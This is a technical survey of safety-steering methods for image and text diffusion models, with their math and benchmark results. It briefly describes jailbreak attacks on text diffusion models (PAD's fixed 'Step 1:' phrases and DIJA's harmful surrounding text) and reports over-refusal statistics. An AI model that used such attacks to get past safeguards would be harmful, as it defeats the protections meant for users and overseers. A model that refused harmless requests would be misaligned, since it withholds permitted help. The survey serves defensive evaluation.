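Safety tests for image models mostly measure how often a model still produces nudity or violence. Researchers run the model on a fixed list of adversarial prompts designed to get unsafe pictures past a safeguard. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that yield a picture a detector judges unsafe. Three commonly used lists are Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion. The detector is usually NudeNet, a small network that recognizes nudity, and the model is usually Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022.

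### The right weight for steering away

A safety rule says what a picture must not contain, and most detectors return the probability that a picture is unsafe. Let q be the probability that a noisy sample x̃ will end as an unsafe picture. The noisy likelihood of ending safe is then 1 − q, so exact steering adds

∇ log(1 − q) = −∇q / (1 − q) = −[q / (1 − q)] ∇ log q

This guidance subtracts the gradient of log q, weighted by the odds q/(1 − q) that the sample ends unsafe. The weight is about 0.01 at q = 0.01, 1 at q = 0.5 and 9 at q = 0.9.

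A simpler method subtracts ∇ log q with a constant weight, where q is the probability that a picture is unsafe. With a weight of 1, the correction is about 100 times too strong at q = 0.01 and nine times too weak at q = 0.9, so it changes safe pictures too much and unsafe ones too little. It also targets the wrong distribution, the prior divided by q. Under that distribution, lowering q from 1% to 0.01% makes a picture 100 times more probable, compared with about 1% more probable under exact conditioning.

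The same weight appears if one changes the clean estimate instead of adding a gradient. Of the clean pictures that x̂ averages over, a share q is unsafe:

x̂ = (1 − q) x̂_safe + q x̂_unsafe

Solving for the average of the safe pictures alone gives

x̂_safe = x̂ + [q / (1 − q)] (x̂ − x̂_unsafe)

By Tweedie's formula, x̂_unsafe − x̂ equals σ² ∇ log q, so the two corrections are identical. Kim, Kim and colleagues based the Safe Denoiser (2025) on this principle. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) describes the method as steering samples away from a "negation set" of unsafe examples.

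An exact safe denoiser needs both x̂_unsafe and q, which a method that has only a set of unsafe pictures must approximate. A natural estimate of x̂_unsafe is the average of those pictures, each weighted by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from x̃. Estimating q is harder because it also depends on how densely safe pictures surround x̃, and a diffusion model provides scores rather than densities.

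Closeness to reference pictures is also a poor guide at low noise. In the earlier example of two small pictures about 17 units apart, the exponential is about 10⁻⁶⁰ at σ = 1. So a new unsafe picture whose pixels don't closely match those of any reference would get almost no push late in the run.

### Methods that use a classifier's gradient

Choi and Yoon apply the negation formula directly. They work with flow models that need only four or eight steps, which leaves little opportunity for gradual correction. Their method, VESFlow, adds the following term to the model's velocity:

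[t / (1 − t)] ∇g(x̂) / (1 − g(x̂))

t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture), and g is the detector's probability that a picture is unsafe. Because ∇g = g ∇ log g, this is the exact weight with g(x̂) in place of q. The sign is positive because the velocity points toward noise and the sampler moves in the opposite direction.

Like other training-free methods, VESFlow applies a classifier trained on clean images to the clean estimate x̂. It takes the gradient with respect to x̂ instead of the noisy sample, which avoids a backward pass through the generator but makes the formula infinite at t = 1. The full chain rule would multiply the gradient by (1 − t)/t² times the covariance of the possible clean images, and the factor 1 − t would cancel the one in the formula's denominator. Choi and Yoon instead cap t in the denominator.

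Much of the effect of steering comes from the first step. On Ring-A-Bell prompts with the eight-step model, attack success was 64.6% without steering and 26.6% with it, but 58.2% when steering skipped the first step. Yet the detector is least reliable at that step, where the predicted clean image x̂ is an average of all the images the prompt could produce.

*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) uses foundation models instead of a dedicated nudity detector. One version uses CLIP to compare the clean estimate with 17 words related to nudity and with the names of 100 everyday categories. The other asks a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, whether the picture contains nudity, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Both versions produce a raw score ℓ, which a logistic function turns into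 q.

The paper's derivation subtracts ∇ log q with a constant weight, which is incorrect. Its algorithm instead subtracts ∇ℓ with a strength proportional to q. This weight is correct up to an overall scale, because −q∇ℓ = ∇ log(1 − q). But the algorithm departs from the formula by switching steering off whenever q is 0.5 or less, so a sample with a 45% chance of ending unsafe gets no correction.

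Safe text-embedding guidance (STG) applies a classifier's gradient to the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, instead of to the sample. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. STG scores the clean estimate with the classifier, differentiates the score with respect to the embedding, moves the embedding toward safety, and then denoises with the new embedding. Because the sample itself gets no likelihood gradient, STG does not target the posterior for the original prompt.

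A detector's scores may rank pictures correctly without being calibrated probabilities. In a two-dimensional example with such a score, ordinary guidance ended up farther from the correct distribution than STG did. On ordinary captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID was 23.22 without steering, 26.90 with ordinary guidance and 22.00 with STG. However, STG used 45 GB of memory at full precision, compared with 8 GB for the unsteered model, because each update requires a gradient through the generator.

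### Methods that use words or reference pictures

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from 2022, was an early method of this kind and remains a common baseline. At each step, the generator makes one prediction for the user's prompt and another for a list of unsafe words, and SLD pushes the sample away from the second. As in classifier-free guidance, the difference between a prediction with words and one without them approximates a likelihood gradient. But this likelihood is the generator's own estimate of how well a picture fits the words, so SLD can make mistakes where the words don't match the content the operator wants to exclude.

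SAFREE (2025) finds the directions that unsafe words span in the text embedding space and removes the prompt's components along them.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a control layer to SLD or SAFREE. At each step, the layer measures how well a candidate correction matches the unsafe direction and how much it overlaps with the rest of the prompt. It then applies the correction in full, removes part of the overlap, or leaves the original safeguard's step unchanged. The added correction fades out over the last 28% of the run. The layer adjusts its strength to the sample, as the negation formula requires, but does not estimate q.

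Safety-Guided Flow (2026) belongs with the Safe Denoiser. It treats several methods for pushing samples away from unsafe reference images as gradients of a single potential, and it finds that the push should be active only during a critical window.

| Method | Source of the push | Classifier gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Generator's prediction for unsafe words | No, prompt-based substitute |
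| SAFREE | Unsafe directions in the text embedding | No, prompt-based substitute |
| Safe Denoiser | Unsafe reference pictures | No, example-based estimate |
| Safety-Guided Flow | Unsafe reference pictures | No, gradient of a potential |
| STG | Detector applied to the clean estimate | Yes, but it moves the text embedding |
| Modular Energy Steering | CLIP or a vision-language model | Yes |
| VESFlow | Detector applied to the clean estimate | Yes |
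| Decoupled Safety Control | Predictions that SLD or SAFREE already make | No, prompt-based substitute |

### Attack success and image quality

The October 2026 comparison in *Decoupled Safety Control* uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. An attack succeeds if NudeNet gives the picture a nudity probability above 0.6. The last two columns give results for ordinary captions, and a higher CLIP score means the pictures match their captions more closely.

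| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |
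| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 | 30.36 |

The new layer clearly improves both safeguards and adds only 0.16 seconds per picture to SAFREE. However, about one in six attempts succeeds on MMA-Diffusion, the hardest of the three sets. That set has 1,000 prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate run from roughly 15% to 19%. Ring-A-Bell is much smaller, and in the best result two of its 79 attempts succeed.

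On the same base model, the classifier-based method of Tan and colleagues did slightly better on MMA-Diffusion, where attack success fell from 95.2% to 15.5% with CLIP and to 11.5% with the vision-language model. On the other two sets, the CLIP version did worse than both systems with Decoupled Safety Control, at 10.1% on Ring-A-Bell and 21.8% on UnlearnDiff. The vision-language version beat both systems on Ring-A-Bell, at 1.3%, but only one of them on UnlearnDiff, at 7.8%. The UnlearnDiff figures are not quite comparable, because Tan and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe at a NudeNet probability of 0.45 or higher. The FID rose only slightly, from 20.50 to 20.73 with CLIP and 21.11 with the vision-language model, while time per picture rose from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 and 10.3 seconds, respectively.

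The CLIP version did much worse on image quality with Stable Diffusion 3, a newer flow model. Attack success on MMA-Diffusion fell from 63.9% to 13.7%, but the FID nearly doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues call this increase in FID a slight degradation, which is hard to accept. They also observe high-frequency texture in some steered images, a possible sign of adversarial gradients.

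Choi and Yoon compare methods on few-step models and guide VESFlow with a nudity detector other than NudeNet. The FID values in their table are high partly because they use only 1,000 images.

| Method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, 8 steps, unsteered | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% | 62.31 |
| + STG | 65.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 62.29 |
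| + Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.22 |
| + VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 62.07 |
| MeanFlow, 4 steps, unsteered | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% | 59.95 |
| + STG | 67.1% | 40.3% | 76.0% | 60.08 |
| + Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% | 60.50 |
| + VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 59.98 |

VESFlow greatly reduces nudity, but more than 40% of the violence prompts still succeed on both models. Choi and Yoon found no comparable open detector for violence, so they trained a small one, and they kept the settings they had tuned for nudity. On MMA-Diffusion, VESFlow and Decoupled Safety Control each leave between a sixth and a fifth of their model's original rate. VESFlow's final rate of 7.5% is lower mainly because the MeanFlow model starts at 41.7% instead of 96.2%. The prompt sets also differ, with 400 prompts for VESFlow and 1,000 in the October comparison.

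VESFlow uses a filter that compares each prompt with unsafe words and skips steering when there is little similarity, so its nearly constant FID on harmless captions mostly measures the unsteered model. Without the filter, steering still preserved image quality at moderate settings, but the FID reached 67.47 at the strongest setting.

### Disagreement between evaluations

Results for the same method can vary widely between papers. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) reports a 60.3% attack success rate for SAFREE on MMA-Diffusion, close to the 60.1% in the October comparison. Adding Safety-Guided Flow reduced the rate only to 58.1%, compared with 42.3% in the October comparison. Each group was evaluating a competitor's method, and small differences in settings may explain the gap.

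Reported results for STG vary even more. Na and colleagues report that it blocked between 79% and 92% of Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, depending on its settings. They used NudeNet both to guide generation and to evaluate the images, so these figures may be too favorable. Park and colleagues measured attack success rates against STG of 45.6% on Ring-A-Bell and 84.6% on MMA-Diffusion.

Copying numbers between papers has also caused confusion. Tan and colleagues' table has one row for Safety-Guided Flow, with 5.1% on Ring-A-Bell and 29.7% on MMA-Diffusion. In the October comparison, the 5.1% belongs to SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow and the 29.7% to SLD with Safety-Guided Flow. The row appears to combine the best results of two systems, neither of which achieved both.

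### Conflicts between kinds of harm

An operator usually wants to exclude several kinds of content at once. The negation formula handles this without difficulty. If qᵢ is the probability that a sample ends with harm i, and no picture shows two harms, then

∇ log(1 − q) = −Σᵢ [qᵢ / (1 − q)] ∇ log qᵢ

Each harm's weight is proportional to its probability. For a sample with an 80% chance of ending as sexual content and a 1% chance of ending as hateful content, the weights are about 4.2 and 0.05, so the direction for hate hardly affects the result.

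SLD instead combines all the unsafe words into one direction. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, measured the consequences on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Words that SLD steers away from | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
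| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from hate made sexual prompts produce more harmful images than no steering did. Steering away from every category at once weakened the effective direction so much that nearly half the sexual prompts still produced harmful images. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the categories' directions pointing different ways and partly canceling.

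The remedy computes a direction for each category at every step and uses only the one closest to the direction of the user's prompt, which roughly approximates the weights in the formula. It reduced the rate of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% on one benchmark and from 12.7% to 10.2% on another, with almost no change in FID. Asking GPT-4o to choose the category once, before sampling, was less reliable and raised the harmful rate on one benchmark from 15.7% to 20.1%.

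Modular Energy Steering avoids some of the problem by combining words through the logarithm of the average of their exponentiated CLIP scores. The gradient of this expression weights each word by its share of the summed exponentials, so the word that best fits the picture dominates. Tan and colleagues used this to suppress up to nine celebrities at once while other celebrities remained recognizable, but a smaller CLIP model scored the results and may share the guiding model's errors.

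Park and colleagues question whether unsafety is a single thing. They examined Stable Diffusion's text encoder using 210 unsafe terms, 30 in each of seven categories. Capturing most of the terms took about 22 directions for each category and about 187 for the pooled set, whereas a few would have been enough if the categories had a common core. Directions fitted to six categories covered the seventh poorly, and adding more directions did not close the gap.

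Removing more directions also damages harmless prompts. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones. It caught 94.5% of new unsafe terms and misclassified 3.4% of ordinary ones, but it also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms on related subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies. A fixed set of directions thus either misses unsafe content or distorts legitimate requests. Their evidence concerns text embeddings, so it applies most directly to SAFREE. A classifier applied to the image can in principle distinguish a boxing match from an assault, but it also has to trade missed unsafe images against false alarms.

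CALM pairs unsafe phrases with harmless counterparts and moves only the relevant parts of a prompt toward the harmless side. On MMA-Diffusion, 18.2% of attempts still succeeded. CALM's FID was 24.68, compared with 24.53 for the unprotected model. On another benchmark covering seven kinds of harm, the average share of unsafe images fell from 37.8% to 15.9%.

### Losses that FID and CLIP scores miss

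A safeguard can improve the FID while changing what the pictures show, which is why several safeguarded models score better than the original. CLIP scores are also insensitive to details. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a picture with the wrong number of vases or a beak of the wrong color can get a higher CLIP score than the correct one.

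TIFA breaks about 4,000 prompts into more than 25,000 questions about objects, colors, counts and relations, which a vision-language model answers from the generated picture. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3. SLD scored 73.9, a relative loss of 3.1%, while methods that retrain the text encoder lost up to 21.2%. One retrained encoder, DES, improved the FID from 17.23 to 16.23 but lost 6.2% on TIFA and did especially badly on prompts about food.

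On a second benchmark, SLD's average fell by 3.9%, but the share of pictures that correctly showed two requested objects fell from 34.9% to 25.8%. Yousaf and colleagues did not test STG, Modular Energy Steering or VESFlow, and the papers on those methods report only general measures of similarity and quality. These results therefore do not show whether steering with a classifier preserves counts and relations.

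Retraining the text encoder also offers much stronger protection in this comparison. The average attack success rate over five prompt sets was 67.6% for the original model, 59.8% with SLD and 1.0% with DES. Yousaf and colleagues added two terms to the training of DES to preserve distances between embeddings. Their version had an attack success rate of 1.2% and a TIFA loss of only 1.2%. Training it took two passes over 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, far less work than retraining an image generator. For an operator who has the weights, a modified text encoder may therefore be a better first measure against a known kind of harm than steering, and the two can work together.

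### What automatic detectors miss

*Decoupled Safety Control* includes a rare check against human judgment. Five doctoral students labeled the pictures for all 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the share of pictures each judge labeled unsafe.

| Judge | SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control |
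|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| Human annotators | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

Decoupled Safety Control did better than Safety-Guided Flow according to both people and all the detectors, but their estimates of how much unsafe content remained differed. NudeNet's rate was 14 percentage points below the human rate for SLD with Safety-Guided Flow, but slightly above it for both systems with Decoupled Safety Control. The two newer detectors' rates were only about half the human rate in the last column. An error that varies with the safeguard is worse than a constant one because it can change how large an improvement appears.

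On a benchmark with seven kinds of harm, Decoupled Safety Control reduced SAFREE's harmful rate by 42% (from 15.3% to 8.8%) as measured by the standard classifier, but by 18% (from 13.0% to 10.7%) as judged by annotators.

Most evaluations also generate one picture per prompt, although a user can try again. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if any of them was unsafe. For sexual prompts on the unprotected FLUX.1 Dev model, 16.5% of pictures were unsafe, but 44.6% of prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. That figure would have been about 84% if every picture had carried the same independent risk, so some prompts evidently fail repeatedly while others rarely do. With a one-picture success rate of 16.7%, a persistent user could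 therefore succeed on a much larger share of prompts, but that share can't be calculated from the rate alone.

The fixed lists also provide little evidence of how well a safeguard withstands an attacker who adapts to it. Na and colleagues included one attack with access to the model and used it to test training-free methods on top of a retrained generator. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows CALM's phrase pairs and thresholds remains harder to defend against.

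### Newer base models

Most of the results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, whose text encoder was trained with CLIP. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 also use language models as text encoders. Choi and Yoon explain that these encoders spread the meaning of a prompt over the whole embedding, so removing unsafe words or directions removes less of the unsafe meaning.

The evidence on FLUX supports this explanation. Park and colleagues found that SAFREE barely lowered attack success on Ring-A-Bell, from 73.4% to 72.2%. In tests by Xue and colleagues covering seven kinds of harm, SAFREE raised the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture from 54.0% to 61.3% on FLUX.1 Dev. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it lowered that share from 77.8% to 67.0%.

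Other safeguards transfer better to newer models, but a lot of unsafe content remains. CALM reduced attack success on FLUX from 73.4% to 43.0%. Xue and colleagues steered the network's internal activations, without a likelihood, and lowered the share of failing prompts to 38.0% on FLUX and 55.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. At its strongest reported setting, STG raised the share of violence prompts on FLUX that gave safe pictures from 11% to 70%. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports a more encouraging result for Stable Diffusion 3, where adding it to SAFREE reduced attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%. That test again used 79 prompts, and the paper gives no MMA-Diffusion result for Stable Diffusion 3.

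### Evidence about deployed products

All the experiments in this section use models that anyone can download. None tests a commercial image service or documents whether a provider uses likelihood guidance in its product. A commercial service may combine a prompt filter, a modified model, steering and a check of the finished image. The attack success rate for one of these layers does not give the rate for the whole system, since prompts that get past one layer may also be more likely to get past another.

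These papers cite little public evidence. Tan and colleagues cite news coverage of X's decision, after a backlash, to stop Grok from undressing pictures of real people. This coverage shows that the problem has occurred in a widely used product, but not which technical safeguard was in place or what replaced it. Park and colleagues note that attackers have bypassed deployed filters.

The benchmarks also leave out the task in the Grok case, because they start from a text prompt, while undressing a real person usually starts from a photograph. Tan and colleagues test nudity and identity separately, but an image service that must exclude sexual pictures of identifiable people has to recognize the combination. A nudity detector alone would also block lawful artistic nudes, and an identity detector alone would block ordinary portraits. *Decoupled Safety Control* describes its method as one practical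 layer and recommends additional review for sensitive deployments.

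## Safety tests for text generation

Language models write text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A picture is still a picture if every pixel changes by 1%, but a token can only be replaced with another token from the list, so "kill" can't be moved 1% of the way to "help".

Models represent each token by a vector, its embedding, and a gradient can move that vector. Suppose two tokens have embeddings at −1 and 1 on a line. A step of 0.3 moves the first to −0.7, and rounding to the nearest token returns it to −1. Only a step longer than 1 has any effect after rounding, and it replaces the whole token.

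Bayes' rule needs no gradient. An autoregressive model gives each possible next token v a probability, and conditioning multiplies it by a second factor:

p(v | text, y) ∝ p(v | text) × p(y | text, v)

The second factor is the probability that a text continuing with v will meet the condition once complete, so it plays the role of the noisy likelihood. Computing it exactly would require averaging the classifier's output over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions left, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations.

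### Early gradient methods

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the model's hidden states instead of the text. Hidden states are the continuous internal values from which the model computes its next prediction. Before generating each token, PPLM adjusts these values with a few gradient steps to improve a classifier's score, then samples from the altered prediction. The output always consists of real tokens, but each one takes several forward and backward passes, and the classifier's score is based on little beyond the text so far.

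Two methods from 2022 run Langevin dynamics on a whole sentence. COLD, by Qin and colleagues, replaces each word with a list of scores over the vocabulary, samples these scores, and converts them to words only at the end, so a mixture of words that satisfied the constraint may become a sentence that does not. MuCoLa, by Kumar and colleagues, works on embeddings and moves each one to the nearest token's embedding after every step. COLD's tests included writing sentences with given words, and MuCoLa's included avoiding toxicity, where it improved on earlier methods.

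### Estimating the outcome from one continuation

SConE, a method for autoregressive models, directly estimates the second factor in Bayes' rule. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues designed it in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) for conditions that only a classifier reading the complete text can judge. They point out that drawing complete texts until one passes can take exponentially many attempts. Particle methods check the text during generation but can also need exponentially many samples.

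For each likely next token v, SConE does the following:

1. Guess the rest of the text with a small auxiliary model. Call the complete text s.
2. At each position, compute which other tokens would fit, given the rest of s. This defines a cloud of similar texts in which every position varies independently.
3. Compute the average embedding of the cloud. Because the positions are independent, this takes one weighted sum per position.
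4. Run the classifier φ once on s and estimate its average score over the cloud as φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (average embedding − embedding of s).
5. Raise or lower the probability of v according to the estimate.

SConE uses the gradient only to predict how the score varies among similar texts, so it does not have to move any token along the gradient. The computation per token depends on the number of candidates for v, so unlike with resampling, it does not grow as compliant texts become rarer. However, the estimate covers only texts similar to s. If s is toxic and the harmless continuations look nothing like it, the estimate leaves them out.

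Ahmed and colleagues report satisfaction rates above 95% for toxicity, sentiment and topic, with no loss of text quality. The algorithm as printed would steer only weakly if φ returned probabilities. It exponentiates the estimates before using them as weights, so a token certain to succeed would get only 2.7 times the weight of one certain to fail. Exact conditioning would rule out the token certain to fail. The code may use a different scale, such as log-probabilities.

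### Counting matches with unsafe texts

Diffusion language models work on all positions together. Masked models such as MDLM and LLaDA start with a text of only blanks, called masks. At each step, the network predicts a distribution over tokens for every blank, and the sampler fills in some of the blanks. Filled positions normally don't change.

This prediction is the clean estimate for text. If each token is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the average of many such lists is a list of probabilities. A sampler can draw tokens directly from these probabilities, whereas an average of many pictures is a blur.

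The Safe Denoiser's formula, which moves the clean estimate away from the average unsafe sample, therefore also applies to text. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) use it in SAD, which they present in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*. SAD needs a reference set of unsafe texts, and they recommend 500 to 1,000, but it needs no classifier during sampling.

SAD has to decide how relevant each reference is to the unfinished text. The exact measure is the probability that masking the reference at random would have produced that text. Let α be the chance that a token is still visible at the current noise level. If every visible token matches the reference, the probability is

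α^(number of matches) × (1 − α)^(number of masks)

and a single mismatch makes it zero. With α = 0.4, three matches and five masks, it is about 0.005.

### Whether SAD is provably safe

The exact measure fails in practice because the model generates the visible tokens, so after a few steps no reference matches all of them and every probability is zero. SAD therefore gives each mismatch a small factor, roughly one divided by the vocabulary size, instead of zero. It also replaces the product over positions with a geometric mean, because a product of hundreds of small factors would underflow to zero.

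The geometric mean greatly weakens the comparison between references. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one more match multiplies the product by about 100,000, but after the geometric mean over a 128-token reference, the factor is only 1.09. Long references therefore get similar weights, and SAD mostly steers away from the words that unsafe texts tend to have at each position rather than from the particular text that the output resembles.

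SAD also approximates the strength of the push, which in the exact formula is the odds that the text will end up unsafe. SAD estimates only how well the text fits the unsafe references and replaces the rest of the formula with a constant η, which the operator tunes. When every token is masked, all references fit perfectly, so the estimate is 1, its maximum, whatever the prompt. With η = 1, the first push is far too strong for prompts that rarely lead to unsafe text. Yusuf, Jiang and Park acknowledge that the estimate cannot distinguish a text close to the unsafe set from one close to everything.

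Finally, SAD applies the correction to log-probabilities. If p is the model's probability for a token, u is its frequency in the weighted references and β is the strength, the new probability is proportional to

p^(1+β) / u^β

The exponent 1 + β makes the model's most likely tokens even more likely, as a lower sampling temperature would. This may explain why perplexity fell from 49.0 to 34.6 in one test. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, and low values usually indicate fluent text.

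The proof for SAD covers only the exact formula, and no bound limits the error from the approximations, although the paper's abstract describes SAD as steering text toward "provably safe regions". Yusuf, Jiang and Park write that practical SAD is not a safety certificate. *The Tokens Strike Back*, a follow-up paper by Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), states that the implementation offers no theoretical safety guarantees.

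Even the exact formula would not guarantee safe text if the sampler fills several blanks at once. Suppose "mix _ with _" has two equally probable safe completions, "bleach with water" and "oil with vinegar". The exact formula gives each of the four words a probability of one half in its position. A sampler that fills both blanks independently writes "bleach with vinegar" a quarter of the time, and that mixture releases chlorine gas. SAD's tests with adversarial prompts generate 128 tokens in 64 steps, or two per step on average.

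### Hazards, memorization and adversarial prompts

On toxic prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, SAD lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 38.4% to 32.6% with MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% with LLaDA. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify content, labeled the outputs as safe or unsafe. These results use the best of three reference sets, which came from the same collection as the prompts.

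The number of references had a modest effect. In a separate run with MDLM, the unsafe rate was 37.8% without SAD, 34.8% with 100 references, 31.2% with 1,000 and 32.8% with 5,000. Yusuf, Jiang and Park attribute the slight rise at 5,000 to additional references diluting the relevant ones, as one would expect from the similar weights. SAD adds little computation, reducing LLaDA's speed by 18% when active for a quarter of the steps.

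In the memorization test, the references were training texts that the model should not reproduce. The researchers fine-tuned MDLM on Wikipedia articles for 630 passes, which made it memorize a great deal. They then gave it the first 90% of a text and compared its continuation with the original. SAD at a high strength reduced the overlap only from 18.6% to 16.1%.

Another test hid random tokens and allowed 10,000 attempts to recover all of them. With SAD, the share of texts with at least a 50% chance of full recovery fell from 62.2% to 11.0% when 10% of the tokens were hidden, but stayed at 100% when 3% were hidden. SAD therefore makes exact extraction harder, but it does not protect a text when an attacker already has nearly all of it.

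The adversarial tests used two attacks designed for diffusion models. PAD places fixed phrases such as "Step 1:" throughout the answer, and DIJA surrounds the blanks with harmful text that the model must complete. On WildJailbreak prompts, SAD reduced PAD's success rate against LLaDA-1.5 from 43.6% to 29.0%, but reduced DIJA's only from 64.3% to 62.8%. These figures come from the best setting for each defense. Without SAD, a simple filter that rejects text with unusual perplexity reduced DIJA's success rate to 14.3%.

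SAD also nearly eliminated ordinary refusals. When LLaDA-Instruct received harmful requests without either attack, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 87.4% to 6.6%. The rate of harmful answers stayed near 4% according to the HarmBench classifier, which judges whether an answer fulfills a harmful request. The reference set may have caused the drop in refusals. It consisted of a Llama model's answers to harmful requests, and if some of these were refusals, SAD would have steered away from refusing.

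### Selecting which words to steer

SADDER, the October 2026 successor to SAD, applies SAD's correction only at positions that look risky. It first computes the model's average hidden state over harmful answers and over safe ones. During sampling, it steers a position only if the hidden state there is closer to the harmful average. A variant starts with a warm-up in which SAD steers every position.

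With the LLaDA base model on toxic prompts, 38.6% of outputs were unsafe without steering, 32.4% with SAD and 29.4% with SADDER. SADDER's selection mainly preserves text quality on harmless prompts, where perplexity was 17.5 without steering, 30.0 with SAD and 18.4 with SADDER. On toxic prompts, perplexity was higher with SADDER (42.1) than with SAD (29.3). With a second model, Dream, SAD produced fewer unsafe outputs than SADDER on both prompt sets.

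*The Tokens Strike Back* also tests whether hidden states are a good way to choose which positions to steer, by steering the same number of random positions instead. Across four combinations of model and prompts, SADDER's choice was clearly better in one, by 3.3 percentage points, and clearly worse in another, by 3.4. The other two differences were within the margin of error. Much of the benefit to quality may therefore come from steering fewer positions, regardless of which ones.

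### Refusals and disagreement between judges

In the follow-up's adversarial tests, SAD no longer showed a clear benefit. The PAD attack succeeded on 58.7% of HarmBench requests without steering and 63.3% with SAD for LLaDA-Instruct, and on 51.7% without steering and 52.7% with SAD for Dream-Instruct. These tests used different references, more sampling steps and a higher temperature than the original ones, so they show that the gains depend on the settings but do not refute the earlier results.

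SADDER with a warm-up reduced PAD's success rate against Dream-Instruct from 51.7% to 42.7% according to the HarmBench classifier, and from 64.0% to 55.0% according to Llama Guard. But according to a third judge, WildGuard, the rate rose slightly, from 66.0% to 69.0%.

The disagreement was far larger for DiffuGuard, a defense that re-masks and regenerates suspicious passages. When DiffuGuard was used against DIJA, the HarmBench classifier labeled 33.3% of Dream-Instruct's answers harmful, Llama Guard 84.0% and WildGuard 98.3%. These answers had a perplexity of 537, compared with 11.4 without a defense, so the classifiers were partly rating broken text. With the HarmBench classifier alone, DiffuGuard would have appeared to stop more than half of the successful attacks.

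Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The XSTest benchmark has 250 such requests, and Dream-Instruct refused 55.5% of them without steering. SADDER with a warm-up lowered this to 17.9%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to XSTest's unsafe requests from 0.0% to 6.9%. WildGuard identified both the refusals and the harmful answers, and the percentages exclude answers for which it returned no valid label.

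Refusal rates also depend on the detector. On unsafe requests, LLaDA-Instruct with SADDER and a warm-up opened with a stock refusal phrase 53.5% of the time, but WildGuard counted 97.5% of the answers as refusals. The original SAD paper also searched for stock phrases, so the fall it reported, from 87.4% to 6.6%, may partly reflect a change of wording. The follow-up removed refusals from its references, and SAD with these references left the rate of stock refusals to unsafe requests at 93.7%. Refusals in the original references may therefore have caused the earlier fall, although other settings also differed.

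### Feynman-Kac steering and repeated candidates

Feynman-Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a particle method that scores unfinished texts at intervals. It needs only the values of a reward, such as a classifier's probability that a text is harmless, and not its gradients, so it works with discrete tokens.

The two SAD papers reach different conclusions about Feynman-Kac steering. The first tested it with eight particles on 100 toxic prompts, using MDLM. The unsafe rate was 32%, compared with 42% without steering and 33% with SAD. The run took 8.7 hours, compared with 18 minutes for SAD. Generating eight complete texts and keeping the best took 2.0 hours, so most of the 8.7 hours probably went into scoring unfinished texts.

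The follow-up used LLaDA to generate only 32 tokens per prompt. The table shows unsafe rates on toxic prompts and on prompts from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels. Model evaluations are the number of times the generator runs per text, excluding scoring.

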